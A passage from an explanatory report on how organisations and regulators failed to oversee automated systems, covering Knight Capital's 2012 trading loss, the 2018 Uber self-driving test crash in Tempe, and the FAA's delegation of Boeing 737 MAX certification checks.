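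The New York Stock Exchange's chief executive said the exchange had contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening (Silver-Greenberg and colleagues). Knight had no supervisory procedures for a serious incident and left its technology team to find the fault while the router went on trading. Two unnamed people told Bloomberg News that staff looked through eight sets of software before they understood what had happened (*Knight trading loss linked to dormant software*).

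During the search, the team uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Allspaw points out that going back to the last working version is an ordinary response when trouble follows a new release. At Knight, however, the old version contained Power Peg, and orders carrying the reused flag were still coming in, so Power Peg started on those seven servers too. The SEC order does not give the time of this change, so it cannot be used to work out how much of the loss resulted. The peak in trading at 9:58 is consistent with the change having added to the loss, but does not prove it.

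Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have stopped the orders without anyone having to find the fault first. Traders at other firms told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that brokers normally had a single command for this. It is unclear whether Knight lacked such a command or its staff were unsure who could use it. Stop authority requires both a means of stopping the system and a recognised right to use it. The SEC found that Knight needed clear guidance for technicians on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

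Whoever disconnected SMARS would have been turning away customers on the first morning of a new service, and the system alone accounted for at least about 1 per cent of US share trading. Allspaw (2019) compared the case with the New York Stock Exchange's decision to halt trading in 2015, using the term "sacrifice decisions" for choices to give up one important goal, such as staying open, to protect a larger one. Without guidance, a technician at Knight would have had to make that choice in a few minutes and justify it afterwards.

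### What the chief executive certified

Knight was already under a legal duty to prevent this sort of accident. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. The Code of Federal Regulations, in *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), sets out the duties of a broker with direct access to an exchange. They include:

- controls that reject any order taking the firm past a capital limit set in advance
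- controls that reject erroneous orders, including apparent duplicates
- a written description of the controls
- a documented review, at least once a year, of whether they work
- an annual certificate from the chief executive that the controls and procedures comply with the rule and that the review has taken place.

Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance department discussed the firm's controls with its business and technology staff. They listed the existing controls, confirmed that these worked as intended and concluded that Knight complied, but they did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Later reviews also missed this. Staff disagreed about whether some review procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that they existed, and they spent much of their time correcting the written description.

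An earlier accident had given Knight reason to check its systems more broadly. In October 2011 a trading desk mistakenly used data from a weekend test to quote live prices on Monday morning, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added a line to a checklist. It did not ask whether other systems could also send erroneous orders to the market, and the written description omitted the desk until July 2012.

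In March 2012 the chief executive, Thomas Joyce, signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" in place to comply with the rule. The SEC found the certificate deficient because a firm can have processes and still have inadequate controls. It accepted that the wording was a drafting error and that Joyce believed he was certifying compliance. Eight senior employees had given him signed statements with a similar error, and they also believed they were certifying compliance.

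The wording was the smaller problem, because the correct sentence would have been false if Joyce had signed it. His signature depended on reviews in which nobody had considered a faulty router, much as Metro's signature sheets showed only that a technician had received a bulletin. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's self-regulator, describes periodic testing of the controls as the basis for the certificate. But Knight had already confirmed that its existing controls worked, and testing them would not have revealed that another was missing. When the SEC (2013) announced the settlement, Daniel Hawke, head of its market abuse unit, said brokers must ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what would limit the harm.

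Knight paid a $12 million penalty, equal to about 70 seconds of losses at the incident's average rate, and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and risk controls. This was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule. Knight's shares had already lost three-quarters of their value in two days, and the firm had survived on a $400 million rescue that gave outside investors most of the company. *Knight brokerage exec leaves a year after trading meltdown* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) reported Joyce's resignation two days after Knight completed a merger with a rival, GETCO.

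### Was it simply a technician's mistake?

*Cost of glitch for Knight Capital* (Rexrode, 2012) quotes Joyce as saying on television the day after the accident, "You cannot keep people from doing stupid things." He did not say whom he meant. A commentary in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, claims that the story "starts and ends with human error", although it also stresses the speed of the computers. This view has some merit. If the technician had copied the code to the eighth server, the new release would have replaced Power Peg everywhere, and the accident would not have happened.

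The technician's omission left one server outdated, and that server could cost Knight $460 million because the firm lacked other safeguards. If Knight had deleted Power Peg in 2003, the server might still have mishandled the new orders, but it could not have run Power Peg. A test in 2005 could have revealed the broken counter. An automatic capital limit would have reduced the loss whatever the technician did and, unlike careful copying, would also have protected Knight against the next mistake in SMARS.

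In *Choosing remedies after accidents*, Morris, Moore and Sim describe experiments on why organisations often respond to accidents by trying to correct human error. Many participants chose such remedies after thinking of an "if only" explanation, even in a setting where those remedies otherwise had little appeal. "If only the technician had copied the file" is an explanation of this kind. The SEC's suggestion of a second technician also depends on a person noticing the missed server, and the second technician could overlook it too.

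Allspaw objects more generally that a list of things Knight failed to do cannot explain why its staff acted as they did, and that the SEC judged whether controls were "reasonably designed" by how badly things turned out. JC, a commenter on the post, replied that the SEC had required limits at the point of market access years earlier. JC is right about the capital limits. The rule required controls that rejected orders, Knight's could not reject them, and an inspector could have found this in July 2012, before the accident. Allspaw's objection is stronger against the SEC's claim about a second technician, because the rule does not mention software releases and the SEC said only that a double-check "could have" averted the accident.

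The order also leaves out much of what an investigator would need to judge the people involved. It gives the dates of the decisions to keep Power Peg and move its counter, but not who made them or why. Allspaw notes that electronic trading had no independent accident investigator, comparable to the NTSB, that could have interviewed the technician. He would have first asked what made the technician confident that all eight servers had the new code.

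## The Uber test-car death of 2018: one operator, and cameras that were rarely reviewed

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue. Software was driving the car, a modified Volvo XC90. The operator in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, was there to take over if the software made a mistake, but she was looking down at the centre console, where she had put her phone. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip.

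There were two active failures. The software did not recognise that a person was crossing the car's path, and the operator was not watching the road. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the operator's inattention as the probable cause and lists the failings of Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, the division that developed the software, as contributing factors.

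Uber's cars came from the factory with a system that would probably have braked for Herzberg, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever its self-driving software was in control. Knight Capital, by contrast, had never built the automatic limit that would have contained its losses.

### How the software lost track of a pedestrian

The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then used that type and the object's previous positions to predict its path. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would travel along the lane, and that objects classified as "other" would stay where they were.

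Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's previous positions. Herzberg was walking across the road from left to right, but each reclassification erased the record of her movement.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Radar detects her about 350 feet ahead, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
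| 4.2 to 2.7 | 44.8 to 44.7 | Mostly alternates between vehicle and other | Standing still, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, too late to steer around; emergency recognised and braking suppressed |
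| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the software plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Bicycle | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Uber deliberately programmed the software to wait one second before braking in an emergency. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, about 70 per cent of the acceleration due to gravity, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It checked the hazard during the wait, which ended early if the operator took over, but it did not alert the operator when the wait began. If braking within those limits could still prevent the collision after the wait, the software braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake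 hard just to make an impact less severe.

Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. That was a reasonable worry. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving cars, another vehicle had rear-ended the test car, although the NTSB does not say whether sudden braking contributed.

Removing the one-second wait alone would have made only a modest difference. At the permitted rate of increase, braking needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, and the car had 1.2 seconds left. The software had lost most of the useful time in the preceding four seconds, when it kept reclassifying Herzberg.

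### What Uber expected of the operator

Uber told its operators to keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake. They had to watch the road and the software, take over in an emergency, and record unusual events on a tablet mounted in the centre of the dashboard.

Operators trained for at least three weeks. On a closed course, they practised with motorised dummies that imitated pedestrians, including people crossing away from a crosswalk. Operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians on the road, and Uber's cars had driven the Mill Avenue route about 50,000 times. Uber therefore knew about the hazard, but its software did not treat a pedestrian away from a crosswalk as likely to cross the road.

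Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Video from a camera facing her showed that, on the night of the crash, she looked down towards the bottom of the console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and occurred without incident on the same stretch of Mill Avenue one lap earlier.

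She told investigators that her own phone had been in her bag and that she had been attending to the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had recorded no input from her for 19 minutes. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Complacency does not fully explain it, because she had put the phone in the console before leaving the garage, and Uber prohibited operators from using phones while driving.

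The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the collision or reduced its force. The car came out of a curve only 3.9 seconds before the impact, 243 feet from where it hit Herzberg. To stop in time, the operator would have had to brake fully within the first 1.9 seconds.

### How Uber came to depend on one person

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road. The other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, monitored the car's planned path and recorded anything unusual. In September and October, Uber gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel.

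Uber switched from two operators per car to one because the new tablet had made recording events simpler and because it could then run more cars. But the remaining operator now had to look away from the road to record events. The car also no longer had a second person who could watch the road and might have objected to the operator playing a television show. Vasquez had begun her training in the passenger seat, and switched to training as a sole operator on 25 October.

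Marc Green, a human-factors specialist and expert witness, reports in *Death By Uber 4*, his critique of the official findings, that an Uber engineer raised concerns a few days before the crash. The NTSB does not discuss this warning, which would help show who at Uber knew of the danger and when.

Uber's arrangement with Volvo removed another safeguard. The XC90 came with City Safety, which could warn the driver and brake automatically for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. Volvo had allowed Uber to set up the test cars so that City Safety switched off when Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise one system's commands if both sent them.

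After the crash, Volvo simulated how its City Safety system would have responded to 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and angle. City Safety avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. It would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before impact. In the 17 cases, the car did not need to stop, because slowing down gave Herzberg time to walk clear.

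The exact score deserves some caution, because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, supplied better evidence by driving a standard 2017 XC90 at a dummy pushing a bicycle, at the speed of the Tempe car. The Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of safety redundancy by switching off City Safety without fully replacing it. Uber had not broken any federal vehicle standard, because none required automatic braking.

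Uber had a sensible reason for each decision. Suppressing braking reduced the danger from false alarms, switching off City Safety prevented interference, and removing the second operator freed staff for more cars. But each decision made safety depend more on the person behind the wheel, and nobody at Uber had the main job of considering the combined risk. The company had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, acted as safety manager. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* quotes some of the values that Uber gave staff instead of a safety plan, including "We have a bias for action and accountability".

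### Who watched the operators

Uber's centre in Tempe had 40 cars, 254 operators and 16 supervisors, about 16 operators per supervisor. Every car had a camera facing the operator, so supervisors could have seen who was looking at the road.

Uber said that managers examined videos of operators at random, but admitted that they did so infrequently and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. It kept a record of a check only when the check found a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber used the videos to identify 18 operators who had broken its phone policy. It retrained nine and dismissed nine, although its disciplinary rules prescribed dismissal for using a phone while operating a car.

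It is impossible to tell how common phone use was without knowing how many videos Uber examined. Eighteen offenders would mean it was widespread if managers watched 40 videos, but fairly rare if they watched 4,000. But Uber knew before the crash that some operators used their phones when they were supposed to be monitoring the car.

Removing the second operator also weakened this system of checks. Uber encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke the rules, and these reports usually prompted supervisors to check the video. Operators who worked alone had no colleague in the passenger seat, the person best placed to see them using a phone and report it.

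Nobody had reported Vasquez. The NTSB found no evidence that Uber had examined any of her videos before the crash, and her supervisor did not mention having reviewed one. Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which measured whether she watched the road.

### What random checks can find

An invented example shows how much a modest programme of random checks can achieve. Suppose a company reviews 5 per cent of shifts, chosen at random, and an operator uses his phone in half of his shifts. The chance that he uses the phone on a given shift and that the company reviews that shift is 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5 per cent. Over 60 shifts, about 12 weeks of full-time work, the chance that the company catches him at least once is:

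1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.5)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.78

That is 78 per cent, even though the company reviews only 5 per cent of the shifts. If it reviews 1 per cent, the figure falls to 26 per cent. If it reviews 5 per cent but the reviewer overlooks half the violations, the figure is 53 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the company chooses shifts to review at random, but Uber usually waited for a report. Under Uber's approach, an operator nobody reports is unlikely to be caught, even after years of breaking the rule.

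Random checks need not have taken much time. If each of the 254 operators in Tempe had worked five shifts a week, a 5 per cent sample of shifts would have come to about 64 videos a week, or four per supervisor. Watching four complete shifts would have taken most of a supervisor's week, but watching ten minutes of each would have taken 40 minutes. Ten minutes of video from the night of the crash would very probably have been enough for a supervisor to see that something was wrong.

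Nobody can work out the chance that such checks would have caught Vasquez, because the NTSB does not say how often she had used her phone on earlier shifts. Spot checks also reveal violations only after they happen, so their main benefit may be to deter operators from using their phones.

### Why the NTSB put the operator first

The NTSB found that Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators, and lack of measures against complacency contributed to the crash. It attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department, as contributing factors.

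In the Metro case, the NTSB included an organisation's failure in the probable cause itself, alongside the faulty electronics. It did not explain why it ranked Uber's failures lower. Its finding that an attentive operator could probably have prevented the Uber crash may have been decisive, since the Metro driver could not have stopped in time.

Green thinks the ranking is wrong. He argues that Uber had far more time, knowledge and money to prevent the death than an operator with a few seconds to react. He suspects that the NTSB chose the human act closest to the collision. If so, he says, it applied its own test inconsistently, because the software failed and Herzberg crossed the road in the same few seconds. He also considers "automation complacency" a circular explanation, because investigators infer a state of mind from the crash and then use it to explain the crash.

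The charge of circularity is only partly fair, because investigators had video and streaming records from before the impact that would have shown the operator was inattentive even if the car had not hit Herzberg. But the records do not show why the operator was inattentive. Green points to her many uneventful laps, and the experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues also suggest that the job itself may have been the cause.

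Green even claims that looking away made no difference, because few people supervising a reliable self-driving car would have avoided Herzberg on a dark road. This contradicts the NTSB, which relied partly on a test in which a police officer saw a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. But the officer was driving at 5 mph and presumably knew what to look for. An operator might well have reacted more slowly after dozens of uneventful laps. Still, even late braking would have reduced the impact speed, and Vasquez braked only after the impact.

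Uber made the crash more likely on either Green's account or the NTSB's. If Green is right that hardly anyone could have reacted in time, the case against Uber is stronger, because its design depended on an operator stepping in during an emergency. If the NTSB is right that a careful operator could have reacted in time, Uber had the cameras to check whether its operators were careful.

The NTSB does not assign blame, but its recommendations suggest that it looked to organisations to prevent another death. Of its six recommendations, two went to the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state motor vehicle officials and one to Uber. None concerned an individual operator's conduct. Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice-chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in an added statement. He used the word "complacency" of Uber's managers as well as Vasquez,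 because the managers had decided that they could do without the second person when testing seemed to be going well.

### What prosecutors decided

Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) explains. To avoid a conflict of interest, it sent the case to Sheila Polk, the county attorney in neighbouring Yavapai County.

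In a letter of 4 March 2019, Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and returned the case to Maricopa County. She did not explain her reasons, so it is unclear whether she thought Uber had committed no crime or that prosecutors could not prove one. Her decision came eight months before the NTSB adopted its report. Fortune (2019) reports that she also recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further, and that Uber had by then settled with Herzberg's family.

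Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*). The original charge carried a prison sentence of at least a year, according to the television station KTNV. Her conviction was for an "undesignated felony", which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, questions whether anyone in her position could reasonably have responded at once.

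Only the operator was convicted of a crime. The conviction does not settle how much Uber contributed to the death, because a prosecutor must prove that a particular defendant committed a crime, while an accident investigator can consider any decision that made the death more likely.

### Uber's repairs

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and closed its Tempe operation in May. After an internal and an external review, it resumed testing in Pittsburgh on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

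Uber put a second operator back in each car and worked with Volvo to keep City Safety running. Engineers changed the frequency of Uber's radars and set rules for which system would control the brakes. Within nine months of the crash, they had solved both problems that Uber had given as reasons for switching City Safety off.

Uber also changed its own software. The new version kept an object's previous positions when it reclassified the object, and allowed for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. It no longer suppressed braking in an emergency, and would brake hard even if it could only reduce the force of an impact. Braking could also build up faster, reaching the old maximum in 0.35 seconds instead of 1.4. In Uber's own simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and prevented the collision. Uber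 wrote this version knowing what had gone wrong, so the simulation is weaker evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar hazard.

Uber installed a new camera system that monitored operators continuously and sounded a chime if they looked away for several seconds, which could alert them while there was still time to react. The system also sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. The old cameras had been useful only when somebody decided to check them. Uber also limited each operator to four hours behind the wheel per shift.

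Uber created a safety department under an experienced safety manager, and moved operational safety and training into it from the operations department. Any employee could now report a concern and ask Uber to suspend testing. This gave staff a recognised way to challenge decisions such as the removal of the second operator, but not the authority to stop testing themselves. Uber did not expect to finish its full safety management system until 2024, and the NTSB said in 2019 that the changes only began to address the deficiencies.

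### What Arizona and the federal government required

Arizona had done little to oversee self-driving car tests. The governor's 2015 order allowed testing without an application and created an oversight committee that met only twice. IEEE Spectrum reports that a member told investigators the committee thought many other states' laws stifled innovation without making testing much safer. Neither the committee nor the state's transport and public safety departments had collected any safety information from the companies testing the cars.

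On 1 March 2018, less than three weeks before the crash, Arizona's governor issued a new order requiring companies that tested cars with nobody inside to give the state a written statement about safety, registration and insurance. Companies with a person in the car had to follow only the ordinary traffic laws. Uber always had an operator on board, so it submitted nothing. Like Uber, the state relied on the operator, and it did not ask the company who was checking her work.

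Arizona had the power to stop Uber's testing, and eight days after the crash the governor ordered the transport department to suspend it. But the state had not collected the information that might have given it a reason to act earlier. Metro's overseers, by contrast, had known about unfinished safety work but could not force Metro to do it.

The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, had no safety standards for automated driving systems. It invited developers to submit assessments of their own safety, but did not require the assessments or judge whether they were adequate. By the time of the NTSB's report, only 16 companies had submitted one, while California alone had issued 62 permits for testing with an operator on board. The NTSB asked the regulator to require the assessments and evaluate them, including the plans for keeping operators attentive.

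Pennsylvania responded to the crash with new guidance. A company seeking a permit to test above 25 mph had to provide either a second operator in the front of the car or extra training for a sole operator. Permits were voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state had one and used two operators.

The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit an application, including a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and have experts review it before testing began. When the NTSB adopted its report in November 2019, 20 months after Herzberg's death, Arizona had not changed its requirements, so other companies could still test there with one operator in the car, as Uber had.

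## The Boeing 737 MAX: when a regulator delegates checks to the manufacturer

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve any American-built aircraft before it enters service in the United States. Unlike Arizona, which asked Uber for no safety information before testing began, the FAA asked Boeing for a great deal of information about the 737 MAX, but it let Boeing's employees check most of it. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017. Two 737 MAXs crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

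The most detailed account of the approval is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which followed an 18-month investigation. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and its Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The FAA also commissioned the Joint Authorities Technical Review, in which a former NTSB chairman led specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), covers less ground and takes no position on whether delegation is generally a good idea.

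### What MCAS did

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) so that the MAX would handle like its predecessors. When the angle of attack rose too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

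Each MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. If that sensor falsely showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down, and it could do so repeatedly until the pilots cut electrical power to the stabiliser. Comparing the two sensors' readings would have exposed the error, but Boeing had not programmed MCAS to do this.

The day before the first crash, a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air MAX. It gave false readings on the next flight, and the crew struggled with MCAS until an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told them which two switches would stop it. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log, but not that the crew had used the switches. On 29 October 2018 a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed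 into the sea after 13 minutes, killing 189 people.

On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings soon after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing 157 people.

The active failure in both accidents was a false sensor reading that set off MCAS. Poor maintenance may have contributed to the first crash. The FAA later closed the Florida company that had rebuilt the Lion Air sensor, because it had not kept proper records or shown that it had the equipment and trained staff for its repairs. But even properly maintained sensors sometimes fail, and Boeing had designed the aircraft so that one bad sensor could start a dive.

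### How MCAS outgrew its safety assessment

Boeing first designed MCAS to work only at high speed, in manoeuvres that airline pilots rarely make, and to move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review calls this a change from a "relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

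Boeing's earlier version of MCAS, built for the KC-46 military tanker, had more safeguards. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the controls.

On the MAX, Boeing relied on the pilots to deal with an MCAS malfunction. In its hazard assessment, it did not rate an unwanted MCAS activation as dangerous enough to require a second sensor. That rating depended on how fast pilots would react, and federal guidance assumed that they would respond within four seconds. But in November 2012, more than three years before Boeing made MCAS stronger, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic".

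Boeing also made it harder for pilots to recognise the problem. Senior managers approved the stronger version of MCAS on the morning of 30 March 2016. Shortly after 11 a.m. that day, Boeing's chief technical pilot emailed the FAA asking for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about it.

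Boeing told the committee that it had informed the FAA of the expanded MCAS design "on numerous occasions" and that FAA staff had watched the new version during flight tests. But the international reviewers found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to describe MCAS at low speed. These accounts could both be true, because the reviewers also found that information about MCAS reached separate groups at the FAA in fragments, so nobody there could easily see what the whole system did.

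The rules encouraged this piecemeal view. Because the MAX was a new version of an aircraft the FAA first approved in 1967, Boeing had to show compliance only for the parts it had changed and the areas those changes affected. The reviewers concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule properly, but that the rule did not adequately address how several changes might interact.

### Who checked Boeing's work

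Since 2009 the FAA has fully operated a system called Organization Designation Authorization, under which a company can carry out checks on the FAA's behalf. For the MAX it worked like this:

1. Boeing set out how it would show that each part of the aircraft met the rules, and the FAA decided which of these certification tasks to check itself and which to delegate. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 tasks. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.
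2. Boeing appointed some of its employees as *authorised representatives*, who acted for the FAA on the delegated tasks. It had about 1,500 of them, and it paid and supervised them all.
3. The representatives checked designs and test results against the FAA's rules. If they had a concern, they were expected to raise it with Boeing managers and advisers, who decided what to pass on. They could contact the FAA directly only with technical questions about how to apply its methods.
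4. The FAA checked the tasks it had kept, reviewed some of the delegated work according to risk, and issued the certificate.

Before this system, the FAA appointed individual engineers at Boeing, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that under the old one, he and his colleagues knew they would lose their livelihoods if they didn't make the decisions the FAA would have made. He thought the new system had removed that check. Under the new system, the FAA's specialists received fewer enquiries from Boeing engineers, but they also lost contact with people who might have told them about a problem.

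The FAA meant to delegate only familiar or low-risk work and to keep anything new or critical to safety. MCAS was new to commercial aircraft, and for most of the project the FAA kept responsibility for approving the two main safety analyses that covered it. But in December 2016 it accepted one of them and delegated the final approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, and let Boeing approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the aircraft two months later.

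Which tasks the FAA delegated therefore matters more than the rise from 28 tasks to 79. Delegating a high share was normal at the time. According to FAA figures, four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification work on their own aircraft in 2018. If the FAA had kept both MCAS analyses and given Boeing two routine tasks instead, oversight would have been better with the same number of tasks delegated.

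### Concerns that stayed inside Boeing

Several authorised representatives knew about weaknesses in the MAX before the crashes. The House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

| Date | What a representative knew or asked | What Boeing did |
|---|---|---|
| June 2013 | Colleagues planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system, speed trim | Went ahead after the representative agreed |
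| From 2015 | A test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS | Recorded the result in internal documents |
| December 2015 | Could a single faulty sensor affect MCAS? | Kept the single-sensor design |
| June 2016 | Could pilots cope if MCAS activated repeatedly? | Found "no real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments |
| 2017 | An alert that should warn pilots when the two sensors disagree did not work on most MAX aircraft | Continued to deliver the aircraft |

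One Boeing employee wrote that if MCAS activated repeatedly, a pilot could fight it and gradually end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. Both crews who died faced this situation. The employee saw no other safety issue with repeated activation. In the same month, somebody asked what would happen if a sensor gave a false reading, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately.

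These exchanges show that Boeing's representatives had the expertise to find the fatal weaknesses, since they asked about the single sensor almost three years before the first crash. Unlike Uber's supervisors, who seldom looked at the videos, people at Boeing looked and asked sensible questions, but they could drop a concern after a wrong or complacent answer from a colleague. An FAA engineer with no stake in the delivery date might have asked for proof.

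The representatives may not have broken any rules by keeping quiet. Nobody was required to tell the FAA about the test pilot's slow reaction, for example, and the committee accepts that the regulations allowed some of the omissions. An organisation that depends on its monitors to report bad news needs to make such reporting mandatory.

The 2013 plan is harder to excuse. According to the plan, presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the previous 737 to the MAX without simulator training, so anything new in the cockpit threatened a selling point. Boeing replied to the committee that its staff had repeatedly described MCAS to regulators by name and as new, and the committee concedes that MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system. But the plan's purpose was to reduce the FAA's scrutiny,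 and the representative who agreed to it was supposed to protect the FAA's interests.

Boeing surveyed its representatives in November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the MAX. Of those who answered, 39 per cent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. A whistleblower gave the survey to the committee. Two former leaders of the MAX programme told investigators they had known about the survey but did not think undue pressure was a significant problem.

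The survey shows that Boeing had evidence, before the MAX carried any passengers, that many of its monitors did not feel independent, though it does not prove that pressure kept anyone quiet about MCAS. The FAA had its own evidence from a group of enforcement cases against Boeing, which it settled in 2015 after finding that employees meant to represent the FAA had been representing the company. Boeing paid $12 million and agreed that the two people in charge of the representatives would not argue Boeing's case. The FAA still went on delegating work on the MAX to the same organisation.

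Changing two managers' duties did not remove the basic conflict of interest, because Boeing still decided the representatives' pay and career prospects. Researchers have found the same conflict in experiments with auditors paid by the firms they audit.

### Forty-five people to oversee fifteen hundred

According to the international reviewers, the FAA's office for overseeing Boeing had 45 employees, including 24 engineers, only six of whom were senior. That meant one FAA engineer for every 62 or 63 Boeing representatives. The Transportation Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, counted 42 employees and 23 engineers.

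The reviewers thought that 24 engineers might not be enough. Delegation is meant to let a small staff oversee a large amount of work, so a low ratio is not necessarily a fault, but these engineers also had to do the certification work that the FAA had kept for itself. The office assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's five aircraft programmes, and some were new engineers with little experience of judging whether an aircraft was safe.

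In 2015 the inspector general found that the FAA had no comprehensive method for working out how many people it needed to oversee delegated work. Its inspectors also lacked good guidance on where the risks lay, so they often reported minor matters such as paperwork errors, and hiring more of them might not have changed that.

In February 2017, a month before the MAX was certified, three unions representing FAA staff warned that the Boeing office was concentrating on getting Boeing's products certified and putting little effort into oversight. They also objected to a plan to rely more on audits of aircraft after approval, which they said would probably miss unsafe designs. The unions had an interest in protecting their members' jobs, but they were right about the MAX, as the FAA learned how MCAS really worked only after an aircraft had crashed.

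Many FAA employees shared the unions' concerns. In a survey that ran from October 2019 to February 2020, 54 per cent of respondents in the certification service said the FAA did not delegate appropriately. One respondent compared meetings with Boeing to turning up "to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the safety staff who received the survey answered it, and people with complaints may have been more likely to reply.

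### The case for delegation

The FAA has delegated checks to manufacturers' employees for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries do the same. The people who best understand a new flight-control system usually work for the company that designed it. The FAA would need far more engineers to do all the checks itself, and it would have to recruit many of them from the same manufacturers.

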